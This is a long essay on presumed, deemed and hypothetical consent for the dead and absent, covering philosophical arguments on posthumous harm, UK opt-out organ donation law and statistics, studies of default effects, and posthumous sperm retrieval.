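# Should capable AI systems act on the presumed consent of the dead and absent?

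## What presumed consent is, and whether the dead can be wronged

Presumed consent means acting toward a person who has said neither yes nor no, in the belief that they would agree or already do. For example, an emergency doctor may have an unconscious patient who will die without a blood transfusion. The doctor can't get the agreement a transfusion ordinarily requires, but goes ahead because almost anyone in the patient's place would say yes. Doctors, relatives and executors face similar decisions about the bodies, savings, letters and recordings of people who have died, and so can software that acts on someone's behalf.

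David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) opens with the transfusion case, then makes the patient a Christian Scientist with a strong religious commitment against transfusions. Like the first patient, she is unconscious and has just as much to gain from living. Neither woman has consented or refused. Enoch is sure that the two cases differ morally, but he is not sure that the difference makes treatment permissible in one and impermissible in the other. If he is right, the difference must lie in what each woman would have said.

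### Kinds of consent

Express consent is agreement that a person actually gave, in speech, in writing or on a register. Organ donation after death requires express consent in the United States, either from the donor while alive or from the next of kin afterwards, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Organ Donation* (2006). When the next of kin consent, the consent is express, but it does not come from the person whose organs are donated.

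Tacit consent is also actual agreement, but a person gives it through conduct rather than words. A boxer who climbs into the ring agrees to the punches without saying so. Silence can sometimes convey agreement too. A committee member who keeps quiet when the chair asks for objections has agreed, but only if he was in the room to hear the question.

Deemed consent is a legal rule that counts silence as consent, whatever the person actually thought. The best-known examples are opt-out organ donation laws, which can cover people who never knew the rule existed. Presumed consent is somebody's belief about what another person wants, and it can be false. For example, a passenger who taps a sleeping stranger on the shoulder at the last stop presumes that the stranger wants to be woken. People often call opt-out laws "presumed consent" laws, but a legislature can pass one without predicting what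 anyone wants.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement a person would have given if asked under stated conditions. Enoch adapts an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unstable, and a bystander who does not speak his language holds him back. The man objects, but he would have agreed if he had known about the bridge. Whether a person would have agreed can depend heavily on the conditions chosen. "If she were conscious" leaves an unconscious patient's beliefs and values as they are, and "if he were informed" corrects one belief. "If he were rational" may change so much about the person that the answer is the speaker's own view of what is reasonable.

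Presumed and hypothetical consent usually occur together. When a doctor presumes an unconscious patient's consent, she presumes that the patient would have agreed if conscious. Courts ask a similar question when they use substituted judgment, which means trying to decide as the patient would have decided. Presuming consent is even stranger for people not yet born, because they have no past life from which to infer an answer.

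### What consent does

Consent makes an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong someone. Enoch quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who says consent turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". The bodily movements in each pair may be identical, but with the gift and the dinner party, the owner or host has used a power to change what other people may do. Philosophers call this a normative power, and it usually takes effect only when its holder exercises it.

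Consent can also make an act less wrong without making it permissible. Someone who thinks boxing is wrong will probably still think that punching a willing opponent is less wrong than punching a stranger. In medical cases, there is already a good reason to save the patient's life. A lack of consent may defeat that reason, and consent may remove this obstacle. If so, a prediction that the patient would agree might be enough to permit treatment, even if it doesn't replace consent in every other respect.

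### Whether a prediction can do the same work

One side of the central dispute holds that correctly predicting a person's consent can justify acting on it, because doing so gives them what they wanted. Michael Gill defends this kind of view in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*. The American system treats people who left no instructions as unwilling to donate their organs, while an opt-out system treats them as willing. Both policies rest on a guess about what these people wanted. The standard objection to opt-out systems is that surgeons will sometimes take organs from people who did not want to give them. Gill replies that we should also count the opposite mistake, in which willing donors are buried with their organs. Because the dead can no longer decide anything, he argues, respecting them means following their wishes as often as possible.

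The other side takes its slogan, that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", from Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973). Dworkin was replying to John Rawls, who defended two principles of justice on the ground that people ignorant of their own talents and tastes would agree to them. Dworkin objected that nobody had in fact agreed. He imagined two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other expects to win and refuses. It may well be true that the second player would have accepted a rule requiring them to throw in such a hand if asked before the game. But that matters only because the rule is fair and sensible. If he can answer the argument about fairness, he has no broken agreement to excuse, because he never made one.

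In Dworkin's other example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

Dworkin allowed that such predictions sometimes matter. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, he wrote, it matters whether the man would agree to a transfusion, even if the man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. The man's will was inclined toward the treatment at the time and in the circumstances of the decision, so he lost nothing when the doctor did not consult him. This exception fits emergencies, where the doctor acts on the values the patient holds at the time, better than it fits the dead. Decisions about the dead can be closer to the painting example. A family may be right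 that a man would have let them publish his letters the year he died, and still not know what he would say thirty years later about a use of them that he never imagined.

Enoch partially defends hypothetical consent, but first states the case against it as strongly as he can. Part of that case comes from Dworkin, who argues that a power nobody exercised has no effect, just as water that might have been in the glass does not quench anyone's thirst. The rest concerns what explains why an act is permissible. Suppose the transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented. She would have consented because she wants to live and cares about people and projects. On this argument, those things make the transfusion permissible, and her hypothetical consent is a by-product that adds no justification.

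Enoch accepts every step in the chain except the last. He compares hypothetical consent with explanation in the sciences. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist gives a better explanation by citing the solubility than by citing the particular structure, because any of the others would have had the same result. Similarly, a patient might say yes out of fear, love of life, a sense of duty to her family, or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor may not need to know which. If all that matters is that she would say yes for some reason of her own, her hypothetical consent is itself part of the justification for treating her.

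This reply shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. To show when it does, Enoch compares five patients who need blood. Two are conscious and refuse it, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is anxious about needles. Two more are their unconscious counterparts, who would refuse if awake. The fifth is unconscious and would happily accept. Enoch thinks it is permissible to treat the fifth patient and the unconscious anxious man, but finds treating the unconscious Christian Scientist at least more troubling. Predicting what the patients would say can't explain the difference between these last two, since both would refuse. Enoch explains it by the depth of each refusal. The Christian Scientist endorses hers and regards it as part of who she is, so overriding it is closer to an assault on the self, whereas the anxious man may well wish he were rid of his fear.

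Enoch distinguishes two concerns that people both call "autonomy". Nonalienation is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the last say. In his deliberately trivial example of sovereignty, his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but the decision is his because it is his dinner. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, because other people can act in line with a person's commitments without asking, but it cannot serve sovereignty, because the person never made the decision. Enoch's clearest case of sovereignty is sex, where each person must have the final say and no claim about what someone would have agreed to can replace it.

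The division is persuasive, though it leaves some hard cases. Enoch considers an unconscious Christian Scientist who is entirely sincere but weak-willed, and who would beg for a blood transfusion if she woke up facing death. Her deep commitment conflicts with her predicted answer, and Enoch admits that he does not know which should win. Anyone who proposes to act on a prediction must therefore first decide whether to predict what the person would say or what values the person held.

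Sovereignty is hard to apply to the dead in this scheme. Enoch suggests that it is no longer relevant in the same way once a patient is unconscious. But people can exercise it in advance by signing a register or writing a will. A written refusal is a decision, so overriding it seems to be more than a mistaken prediction of what the person wanted. Where a person left no such decision, only nonalienation still applies, and its force depends on whether a dead person can be a victim.

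### Whether the dead have interests

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because good and bad consist in sensation and death ends sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) fills in the missing steps of the argument. Only pleasant or painful experiences are good or bad in themselves, and anything else is good or bad for a person only through the experiences it produces. Being dead is not an experience and produces none, so it cannot be bad for the person who is dead. Epicurus was writing about death itself, but the same reasoning applies to what happens afterward. If a man wanted cremation and his family buries him, the burial cannot be bad for him because he feels nothing.

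*Contextual Exceptionalism After Death*, a paper on the privacy of health data, uses the philosopher Raymond Belliotti's names for two separate claims about harm. The experience requirement is that nothing harms a person unless they feel it. The existence requirement is that a person must be alive to be harmed.

The first claim has well-known counterexamples. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. He never finds out and never suffers, yet most people would not call him fortunate. The existence requirement is harder to refute. In *Posthumous Harm*, Chris Heathwood (2025) notes that a harmful act can come before its victim exists, as when a company dumps toxic waste near a house and a child born there two years later falls ill. But that child exists when the illness arrives, whereas a dead man no longer exists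 when his family ignores his wishes.

George Pitcher argued in 1984 that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person who was once alive. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) sets out his argument. Pitcher distinguished the ante-mortem person, who once lived, from the post-mortem person, who does not exist. He defined harm as an event or state of affairs contrary to a person's more important desires and interests. People have desires about what happens after they die, so later events can go against those desires. Pitcher's example was Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. In Pitcher's hypothetical version, William has a genetic condition that makes an early death certain, and Berkeley dies first, so he never learns of the loss. On Pitcher's account, Berkeley was still, throughout his life with the boy, a father whose son was going to die young,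 and that was his misfortune.

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, eventually reached the same position. In 1977 he proposed that the real subjects of harm are interests, which can outlive the person who had them. By 1984 he had dropped this idea because it treated each interest as though it were a person, and he adopted the view that posthumous events harm the person who was once alive. On this view, a posthumous interest is one that a living person has and that events after their death can fulfil or defeat.

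The obvious objection is that posthumous harm seems to travel backwards in time. Walter Ott, in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, compares this to reaching back through the decades and hitting his great-grandfather on the nose. Heathwood thinks the objection confuses dependence with causation. If a woman announces that a cigarette is her last but smokes again in five years, the earlier cigarette turns out not to have been her last, but nobody thinks the later one acted on it. Similarly, whether a man's desire for cremation is frustrated depends on what his family does later. If having a frustrated desire is bad for a person, then the man's frustrated desire was bad for him while he had it.

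Hauskeller objects to Pitcher's view on two grounds. He argues that if it is already true today that a man's wishes will come to nothing, the future cannot be open. He also argues that no life would ever be complete. If an author's manuscript burns after her death, her life was worse than she thought, but if somebody discovers a copy two centuries later, her life was a good one after all. Heathwood can answer the first objection. Someone who denies that there are truths about an open future can say that the desire becomes frustrated only when the time comes, which still involves no backward causation. The second objection is harder to answer, and people who find it absurd that a life's value should stay unsettled for centuries will count it heavily against Pitcher.

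Old desires raise a less metaphysical difficulty. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If at fifty he no longer wants to, nobody harms him by leaving him at home. The dead no longer want anything either, so it is unclear why their past desires should count. One reply is that some desires, such as a wish to be cremated, are not conditional on the person still having them when the time comes. Heathwood points out that this reply would also make the boy's desire count if he had insisted at six that he wanted the ride even if he changed his mind. It may be better to conclude only that an old wish is weak evidence when the person had time to abandon it, and stronger evidence when only death ended it.

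Some philosophers avoid most of these puzzles by distinguishing wronging from harming. Hauskeller compares harming a person to kicking them, which requires them to be there, and wronging a person to remembering or slandering them, which does not. He thinks that breaking a promise to a dead friend wrongs the friend without making the friend's life any worse. This view fits ordinary judgment better than the flat Epicurean denial does, but it is open to the same objection. Someone who thinks a victim must exist to be harmed may also think a victim must exist to have rights that can be violated.

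On another view, duties about the dead protect only the living, both the relatives who would suffer and everyone who wants to be able to rely on a will, a deathbed promise or a burial instruction. A corpse is then, in the words of *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation*, "a mere thing". This view explains a good deal, including why the law recognizes wills, but it has trouble with breaches that nobody discovers. If a son secretly burns the diary that he promised his mother to publish, no relative grieves and no member of the public loses confidence. Pitcher and Hauskeller can both say that he wronged his mother. Someone who considers only the living has to say that he damaged a practice on which others depend, even though the practice continues exactly as before.

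### How sure is sure enough

Even those who accept that a prediction can justify acting need to say how confident it has to be. A small calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let p be the chance that the person would agree. Let A be the wrong of acting on someone who would refuse, and R the loss from not acting for someone who would agree. Acting is a mistake only if the person would refuse, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Holding back is a mistake only if the person would agree, so its expected cost is p × R. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)A is less than pR, which rearranges to:

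p > A / (A + R)

If acting on an unwilling person is as bad as failing to act for a willing one, the threshold for acting is a 0.5 probability that the person would agree. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. Suppose eighty of a hundred silent people would agree, and count each failure to act for a willing person as one unit. Holding back from everyone gives a total of 80. Acting on everyone gives 20 if the mistakes are equally bad, and 180 if acting on the unwilling is nine times as bad. The same 80 per cent prediction therefore supports acting in the first case and holding back in the second.

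New evidence can change both sides of the inequality. When the emergency doctor learns that her patient is a Christian Scientist, p falls. If Enoch is right about depth, A rises too, because the likely refusal is one the patient identifies with. When the person is dead, a follower of Epicurus will exclude that person's own interests from A, leaving only relatives and public confidence, but must then exclude them from R as well. Heathwood observes that the dead can presumably be benefited if and only if they can be harmed, so nobody can consistently argue both that a dead person is beyond harm and that the act benefits him.

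The formula offers only two options, acting and not acting, when often a third is to wait, search for a letter or ask somebody who knew the person. It also assumes that p is known, although a figure drawn from the general population may be badly wrong for a member of a small religious minority. Finally, it leaves out benefits to third parties. If acting brings someone else a benefit B whether or not the person would agree, the threshold drops to (A − B)/(A + R). Once B is larger than A, the threshold is below zero, so acting comes out ahead even when the person would certainly have refused. Most people who think consent matters will take this as a sign that overriding it is not just one cost among others.

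The most serious omission is the view that a prediction is not consent. Enoch reports an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil about an absent colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked, but would resent anyone who took it without asking. The chance p that he would say yes is close to 1, but borrowing the book without asking still wrongs him. One repair is to predict instead whether he would accept someone taking the book without asking. Another is to count acting without asking as a wrong of size S, whatever the answer would have been. The threshold becomes (A + S)/(A + R), and if S is at least as large as R, even a certain prediction is not good enough. A strict follower of Dworkin would reject this repair too, because it still treats the missing permission, which only the colleague could give, as a quantity to be weighed.

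## Organ donation under opt-out laws

Wales introduced an opt-out law for organ donation on 1 December 2015 and England on 20 May 2020, according to *Opt out legislation reports* by NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency that runs organ donation across the United Kingdom. Both laws treat adults who recorded no decision as having consented, but hospitals still ask their families, and more than half of those families now refuse.

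### One death in an English hospital

NHS Blood and Transplant estimates that fewer than one per cent of people in the UK die in circumstances that allow donation. Suppose one of them is a 52-year-old woman from York who has a brain haemorrhage and is on a ventilator in intensive care. Her doctors suspect that her brain has permanently stopped working. They carry out tests that confirm her death, and they refer her to a specialist nurse, whose job includes talking to families about donation.

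NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Potential Donor Audit* covers 35,467 deaths in intensive care units and emergency departments in the year to March 2025. Brain-stem tests confirmed death in 1,291 of these patients, and 1,247 of them had no absolute medical bar to donating. Staff asked 1,084 families about donation, 743 agreed, and 694 patients became donors. Patients can also donate after their hearts stop when doctors withdraw treatment. Staff asked 1,827 families about this kind of donation and 970 agreed, but only 704 patients donated, often because they died too slowly for their organs to stay usable.

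The nurse checks the NHS Organ Donor Register, where people can record a decision to donate all, some or none of their organs. By March 2025, 39.6 per cent of people in England had registered a yes and 4.0 per cent a no, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025). In Wales the figures were 43.9 and 5.8 per cent. People can also tell relatives what they want or appoint somebody to decide for them, but the woman from York did neither, and she had not registered a decision.

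Deemed consent therefore applies to her if she was at least 18, had lived in England for more than twelve months, and ordinarily lived there. She must also have had the capacity to understand deemed consent for a significant period before her death. These conditions exclude children, tourists, recent arrivals and people with long-standing severe dementia. They also exclude someone who lives in Chester but dies across the border in Wrexham, because residence and death must be in the same country. For people outside the rule, relatives decide whether to consent, as they did for every silent adult in England before 2020. Deemed consent covers only routine transplants, so surgeons need express consent to take a face or a hand.

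The nurse then talks to the woman's husband. Under England's Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019, he can defeat deemed consent by giving information that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that she would not have consented. The Welsh Act of 2013 has a narrower test that depends on a view she actually held, and a relative or longtime friend must know that her most recent view was against donation. Her husband's own dislike of the idea does not matter under either test.

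In practice, donation under deemed consent can go ahead only with the family's support, as NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) tells the public. Deemed consent permits surgeons to take organs but does not oblige them to. Surgeons also need relatives to answer questions about the patient's travel, infections and drug use to help judge whether the organs are safe to transplant. Few nurses or surgeons would want to operate despite a grieving relative's objection, or to defend that decision in the press afterwards. *Evaluation of the Organ Donation Act* (McLaughlin, 2024), a study of the English law, calls this arrangement by its usual name, "soft" opt-out.

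In the year to March 2026, deemed consent applied in 1,092 cases across the UK, and families refused to support donation in 602 (55 per cent). Another 167 families overruled a relative who had registered or voiced a wish to donate. Across all cases, 57 per cent of families agreed, down from 69 per cent in 2020/21. There were 1,429 deceased donors that year, and 8,280 people were on the active waiting list at the end of March, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026).

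The figures for the previous year, 2024/25, separate England from Wales:

| What the person had decided | England: families asked | England: agreed | Wales: families asked | Wales: agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 1,109 | 86.6% | 52 | 88.5% |
| Silent, deemed consent applied | 872 | 46.3% | 49 | 55.1% |
| Silent, deemed consent did not apply | 264 | 38.3% | 10 | 60.0% |
| Said no | 256 | 0% | 27 | 0% |

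Families can stop a donation that the patient wanted but can't authorize one that the patient refused. None of the 283 conversations about someone who had refused led to a donation. British practice therefore treats taking organs from someone who didn't want to donate as a much worse mistake than failing to take them from someone who did, although the law presumes consent.

In England, the figures for adults who had not made their wishes known differ by only eight percentage points depending on whether deemed consent applied. That difference is hard to interpret because the group to which deemed consent did not apply includes children. How staff approach the family may matter more. When a specialist nurse took part in the conversation, 63 per cent of families agreed to donation, compared with 9 per cent when none did. That difference can't all be attributed to the nurses, because a family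 that refuses as soon as a doctor mentions donation may never meet one.

### Whether opt-out makes fewer mistakes

Michael Gill, whose defence of presumed consent appeared earlier, argues that opt-out laws lead to fewer mistakes about what the dead wanted. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who recorded no choice would have agreed to donate. If surgeons take organs from all 100, they go against the wishes of 30. If they take organs from none, they go against the wishes of 70. Gill regrets both kinds of mistake but thinks neither is morally worse, so he favours the rule that leads to fewer.

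Many people will reply that taking organs from someone who objected is worse than burying someone who would have donated. Medicine makes a similar distinction with the living, since operating on a patient against her will is assault, while not operating on a willing patient is at most neglect. Gill answers that non-interference protects people who can still make their own decisions, and that with the dead only their wishes are left to respect.

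This reply doesn't fully answer someone who believes that her body must be buried whole. Taking her organs would violate one of her deepest commitments, while many willing donors merely wouldn't mind donating. But Gill can concede that a wrongful taking is somewhat worse than a missed donation. If 70 people are willing to donate and 30 are not, the error threshold in the previous section still favors opt-out unless a wrongful taking is more than two and a third times as bad as a missed donation.

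The figure of 70 is harder to defend. It can't come straight from a survey of the whole population, because many of the people who want to donate have already registered and are no longer silent. In March 2025, 41.6 per cent of people in the UK had registered a yes and 3.9 per cent a no, leaving 54.5 per cent who had registered neither. If 70 per cent of the population were willing, and those who registered had recorded what they really wanted, the willing people among the silent would make up 28.4 per cent of the population, or only 52 of every 100 silent people. Opt-out would then be wrong about 48 of them and opt-in about 52, and opt-out would lose its advantage if taking organs from an unwilling person were even a tenth worse than failing to take them from a willing one. For 70 of every 100 silent people to be willing, support in the whole population would have to be about 80 per cent.

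Gill also compares two pure rules, and England has never had either in his sense. Families could consent for silent people before 2020, and they can refuse for them now. If 70 per cent of the 1,092 silent people in 2025/26 were willing to donate, that is about 764 people, but only 490 families agreed. At least 274 willing people therefore did not donate, even if no family agreed to a donation that the patient would have refused. The family check presumably prevents some wrongful takings, but it also causes many of the mistakes that Gill wanted to avoid.

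The rule also affects who stays silent. Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, describe a model by the economists Alberto Abadie and Sebastien Gay. Let v be how much a person prefers donating to not donating, so that v is negative for someone who objects. Let c be the burden of declaring a preference, including the time and the unpleasantness of thinking about death. Under opt-in, people register a yes only if v is greater than c, so those with v between 0 and c are willing to donate but are wrongly counted as unwilling. Under opt-out, people register a no only if v is below −c, so those with v between −c and 0 object but are wrongly presumed to consent. Opt-out makes fewer mistakes if more people have v between 0 and c than between −c and 0.

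In this model, neither rule leads to mistakes about people with strong preferences. This supports Gill's argument, since the only people whose organs were wrongly taken would be those who objected mildly. But the model assumes that everyone knows the rule and can declare a preference equally easily. A devout immigrant who has lived in England for two years and never heard of the register may object strongly but never opt out. In 2024/25, 63 per cent of the families of white patients agreed to donation, compared with 33 per cent of the families of patients from ethnic minorities. If even part of this difference reflects what the patients wanted, a single presumption for everyone will be wrong much more often for some groups than for others.

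### Saunders's defence without a presumption

The philosopher Ben Saunders thinks supporters of opt-out should stop arguing about what silent people want. In *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions* (2012), he argues that consent is an act rather than a state of mind, so showing that someone wanted to donate does not show that they consented. But he argues that under the right conditions, people can consent by not registering an objection, just as a committee member tacitly consents by keeping quiet when the chair asks for objections.

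If Saunders is right, the cases of Gill's 30 people were not mistakes. They consented, even if they privately disliked the idea, just as someone who reluctantly signs a contract has still signed it. The argument also answers Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement, because on Saunders's view the agreement is real.

Silence counts as consent only if people know it will be taken that way, have time to object, and can do so easily and without being punished. The English exclusions partly meet these conditions, because someone who has lived in the country for a year with the capacity to understand the rule has had a chance to hear of it. But no nurse has to establish that the woman from York ever heard of it, and if she hadn't, her silence was no more consent than the silence of a committee member who was out of the room. Saunders could accept this and ask for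 more publicity, perhaps a letter to every adult, but his argument would then support opt-out only where the publicity works.

English law also doesn't quite treat silence as Saunders does. If silence were consent, evidence that the woman would have refused if asked should make no difference, because she had the chance to object and didn't take it. Yet under the 2019 Act, her family can defeat deemed consent by providing such evidence.

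Saunders offered a different argument in *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation* (2010), using an idea from the philosopher David Estlund. Estlund holds that if it would be wrong for someone to refuse, other people may sometimes proceed as though that person had agreed. Saunders applies this to organs, which are useless to the dead and could save several lives. On this view, most people ought to agree to donate, so surgeons may act without their actual consent. The right to opt out protects people with special reasons for refusing, such as religious ones.

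This argument doesn't require anyone to guess what people who stayed silent wanted or to show that they knew the rule. But it puts opt-out far from consent and close to what the Institute of Medicine calls routine removal, a policy that rests on society's claim over dead bodies or on a duty to provide organs. Routine removal can also include a right to opt out, so the two policies may look identical from outside, but officials can't honestly explain them to the public in the same way. A government that relies on Saunders's second argument would have to announce that people owe their organs to others unless they have a good reason to refuse, and few politicians who have passed opt-out laws would want to say that.

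### Whether opt-out produces more donors

Governments usually adopt opt-out laws to get more organs, and much of their confidence in these laws comes from Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. 42 per cent chose to become donors when the default was not to donate, 82 per cent remained donors when the default was to donate, and 79 per cent chose to donate when there was no default.

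Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Between about 4 and 28 per cent of people counted as potential donors in the opt-in countries, compared with 86 per cent to almost everyone in the opt-out countries. These figures became famous, but they are for potential donors, not actual donations. Using data from 17 countries, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out raised actual donations by about 16 per cent.

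In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed the later research, including experiments, comparisons between countries and studies over time. They concluded that rates of consent, donation and transplantation are all higher under opt-out, although the default is only one of many things that affect them.

Some of the largest effects come from comparisons between countries. Felder and Abbasi studied 26 countries from 2002 to 2022 and found that, after controlling for health spending and religion, opt-out countries carried out about 9.6 more transplants from deceased donors per million people each year than opt-in countries. But opt-out laws closely track religion and legal tradition. Ten of the 16 opt-out countries had Catholic majorities, compared with two of the ten opt-in countries, and all five countries with English-style common law used opt-in.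 Statistical controls can't easily separate the effect of the law from the effects of these differences. Only the Netherlands changed its law during the period, in the first year of the pandemic, so Felder and Abbasi couldn't rely on comparing countries before and after a change in law instead.

Studies of countries that switched to opt-out avoid part of this problem. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues, in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (2024), followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after the change. After allowing for each country's existing trend, they found no rise in deceased donation when the law changed and no faster growth afterwards in any of the five.

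Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six places that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 countries that kept opt-in. From the change in donor rates after each switch, they subtracted the change in the opt-in countries over the same years, adjusting for national income and road deaths. They estimated that opt-out added an average of 1.21 deceased donors per million people a year, a rise of 7 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.70 to a rise of 3.12, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a useful increase.

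The number of living donors, who mostly give a kidney to a relative, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 per cent, with an interval from 8.63 to 0.55 fewer. The total number of living and deceased donors fell by 3.38 per million, which was not statistically significant. Donor counts don't directly measure the benefit to patients, because a deceased donor usually provides more than one organ, and a kidney from a living donor tends to keep the recipient alive longer than one from a deceased donor.

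The evidence for a fall in living donors is weaker than its significance level suggests. The estimate was negative in all six places but individually significant only in England, Scotland and the Netherlands, which all switched to opt-out in 2020 or 2021. Hospitals were then postponing operations that could wait, likely including the removal of kidneys from healthy volunteers. England's estimated fall was 7.41 per million, or more than 400 living donors a year, while the whole UK had only 953 in 2025/26. The pandemic probably caused part of a drop that large, even though the opt-in countries went through it too.

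The proposed explanation also has a problem. Güntürkün and colleagues think that people hear about an opt-out law, assume that the shortage is over, and become less willing to give a kidney. In a survey of 435 people, Austrians, who have opt-out, were less willing than Germans, who have opt-in, to donate to friends, distant relatives, acquaintances or strangers. But they were just as willing to donate to close family. Altruistic donations made up only about 10 per cent of living kidney donations in the UK in 2019/20, so even if all of them had stopped, living donation would have fallen by about 10 per cent, compared with the reported 29 per cent.

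Felder and Abbasi suggest a different route, through the relatives. Suppose a patient would gain u from a transplant, a relative cares about that gain to a degree α, and donating would cost the relative l. If the patient has a chance p of getting an organ from a dead stranger, the relative donates only when:

αu(1 − p) ≥ l

As deceased donation rises, p rises and fewer relatives volunteer to donate. Felder and Abbasi estimate that this accounts for half the difference in living donation between opt-in and opt-out countries. But it can't explain much of the fall in living donation that Güntürkün and colleagues found, because deceased donation hardly rose in their data.

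### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they count different outcomes, whether people on a register, deceased donors or transplanted organs. A default can greatly increase the number of people on a register while barely changing the number of deceased donors or transplanted organs. In Austria, 99.5 per cent of people count as registered donors, but this means only that 0.5 per cent have opted out.

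The studies also make different comparisons. Dallacker and colleagues compared each country with its own earlier trend and found no rise in Wales or Argentina. Güntürkün and colleagues compared each country with opt-in countries and estimated gains of 4.92 deceased donors per million in Wales and 5.22 in Argentina. If donation was already growing faster in Wales than in the opt-in countries, continued growth would look like a gain only in the second comparison. Wales has just over three million people, so its estimated gain is only about sixteen donors a year, and a single new team of nurses might make a noticeable difference.

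The estimate for England was 3.25 fewer deceased donors per million. England switched to opt-out two months after the first lockdown, and the share of families who agreed to donation fell from 68.6 per cent in 2020/21 to 58.6 per cent in 2024/25. The new law is hard to blame for that fall, because agreement in Wales, which had already had opt-out since 2015, fell from 69.1 to 57.2 per cent over the same years.

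Opt-out laws also differ in how much power relatives have to refuse. *Opt In?* (Chan, Gupta and Xu, 2026) uses data from 94 countries to compare strict opt-out, where relatives have little such power, with weak opt-out, as in Britain. Donation increased after countries adopted strict opt-out, but weak opt-out had negligible or even negative effects. Strict opt-out is now rare, so a study that averages over recent switches will mostly measure the effect of weak opt-out.

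Chan and colleagues explain this with a model in which the family wants to know what the patient wanted. Under opt-in, registering takes some effort, so a registration is good evidence of willingness. Under opt-out, the family of someone who registered no decision can't tell whether she was willing or just never thought about it. A willing person may also see no point in registering, which leaves her family with less evidence than they would have had under opt-in. In a laboratory experiment that copied these decisions, opt-in generally produced at least as many donations as opt-out, unless registering was costly and the family had almost no power to refuse.

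The British figures fit this account fairly well. Families agree in nearly nine out of ten cases when the patient said yes and in fewer than half when the law deems consent. Some of that gap must come from differences between the families, since people who register probably tend to have relatives who approve of donation. But if opt-out discourages registration, it could also make families less likely to agree. First-time registrations fell by 27 per cent between 2019/20 and 2024/25, from about a million to 727,000. In a board paper, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) suggested that the English law may have made the public apathetic, though it also blamed the end of partnerships with GPs and the pharmacy chain Boots, which had been bringing in registrations.

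### What a default cannot show about wishes

If donations double after a country adopts an opt-out law, the increase doesn't show that most people who recorded no choice wanted to donate, or that anyone's wishes changed. The law lets doctors take organs from people who recorded no choice, so donations would also double if most of them were unwilling but never filled in the form to opt out.

Johnson and Goldstein's experiment shows that accepting a default reveals little about what a person wants. They assigned people to an opt-in or opt-out default at random, so the groups should have had similar views about donation, but 42 per cent were donors in the opt-in group and 82 per cent in the opt-out group. Some people may not have cared enough to change the default, and others may have read it as a recommendation, so neither percentage can be treated simply as the share who wanted to donate.

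The 79 per cent agreement rate when there was no default looks like better evidence and is close to the figure Gill's argument depends on, but it comes from a hypothetical question asked online. Chan and colleagues cite research in which requiring people to choose produced no more registrations than opt-in did. People who say yes in a survey may hesitate when their answer goes on a real register, and it isn't obvious which response better represents what they want.

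If donation doesn't rise after a switch to opt-out, the result is just as hard to interpret. People who recorded no decision may have been unwilling, but it may also be that families refused, too few nurses were available to talk to them, or fewer people died in ways that allow donation. The refusals by 602 British families in 2025/26 are also ambiguous. Some families may have sensed a reluctance the patient never expressed, and others may have believed the patient would have said yes but been unable to face the operation.

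## Having children after death

English law lets surgeons take the kidneys of a man who never said whether he wanted to donate, as long as his family supports it, but it doesn't let anyone take his sperm on the same basis. According to Bassan's (2025) study of Israel, *Posthumous Sperm Use in Times of War*, most countries either ban the use of a dead man's sperm or require that he agreed to it beforehand, and Israel is the main exception.

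Posthumous conception involves two separate acts, retrieval and use. In retrieval, a doctor cuts into the testicle of a dead or dying man and removes tissue, and a laboratory freezes any live sperm in it. Use may come years later, when an embryologist injects a sperm into an egg and a woman carries the embryo. Doctors can also try to retrieve eggs from a woman, but nearly all the laws on the subject deal only with sperm, as *Ethical and Legal Considerations in Posthumous Oocyte Retrieval for Minor Girls* (2026) points out.

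In Ynetnews' *Nearly half of Israeli men oppose posthumous sperm use by parents*, Eran Altman, the director of an Israeli sperm bank, explained that doctors should extract sperm within 24 to 48 hours of death and that after 72 hours it is usually too late. Bella Savitsky, an Israeli public health researcher, lost her son Jonathan in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The army took 48 hours to identify his body, and she needed another ten hours to get a court order. By the time doctors operated, 70 hours had passed and the sperm was dead, according to The Times of Israel's *Slain hostage's mother aims to perpetuate life with son's posthumously retrieved sperm*.

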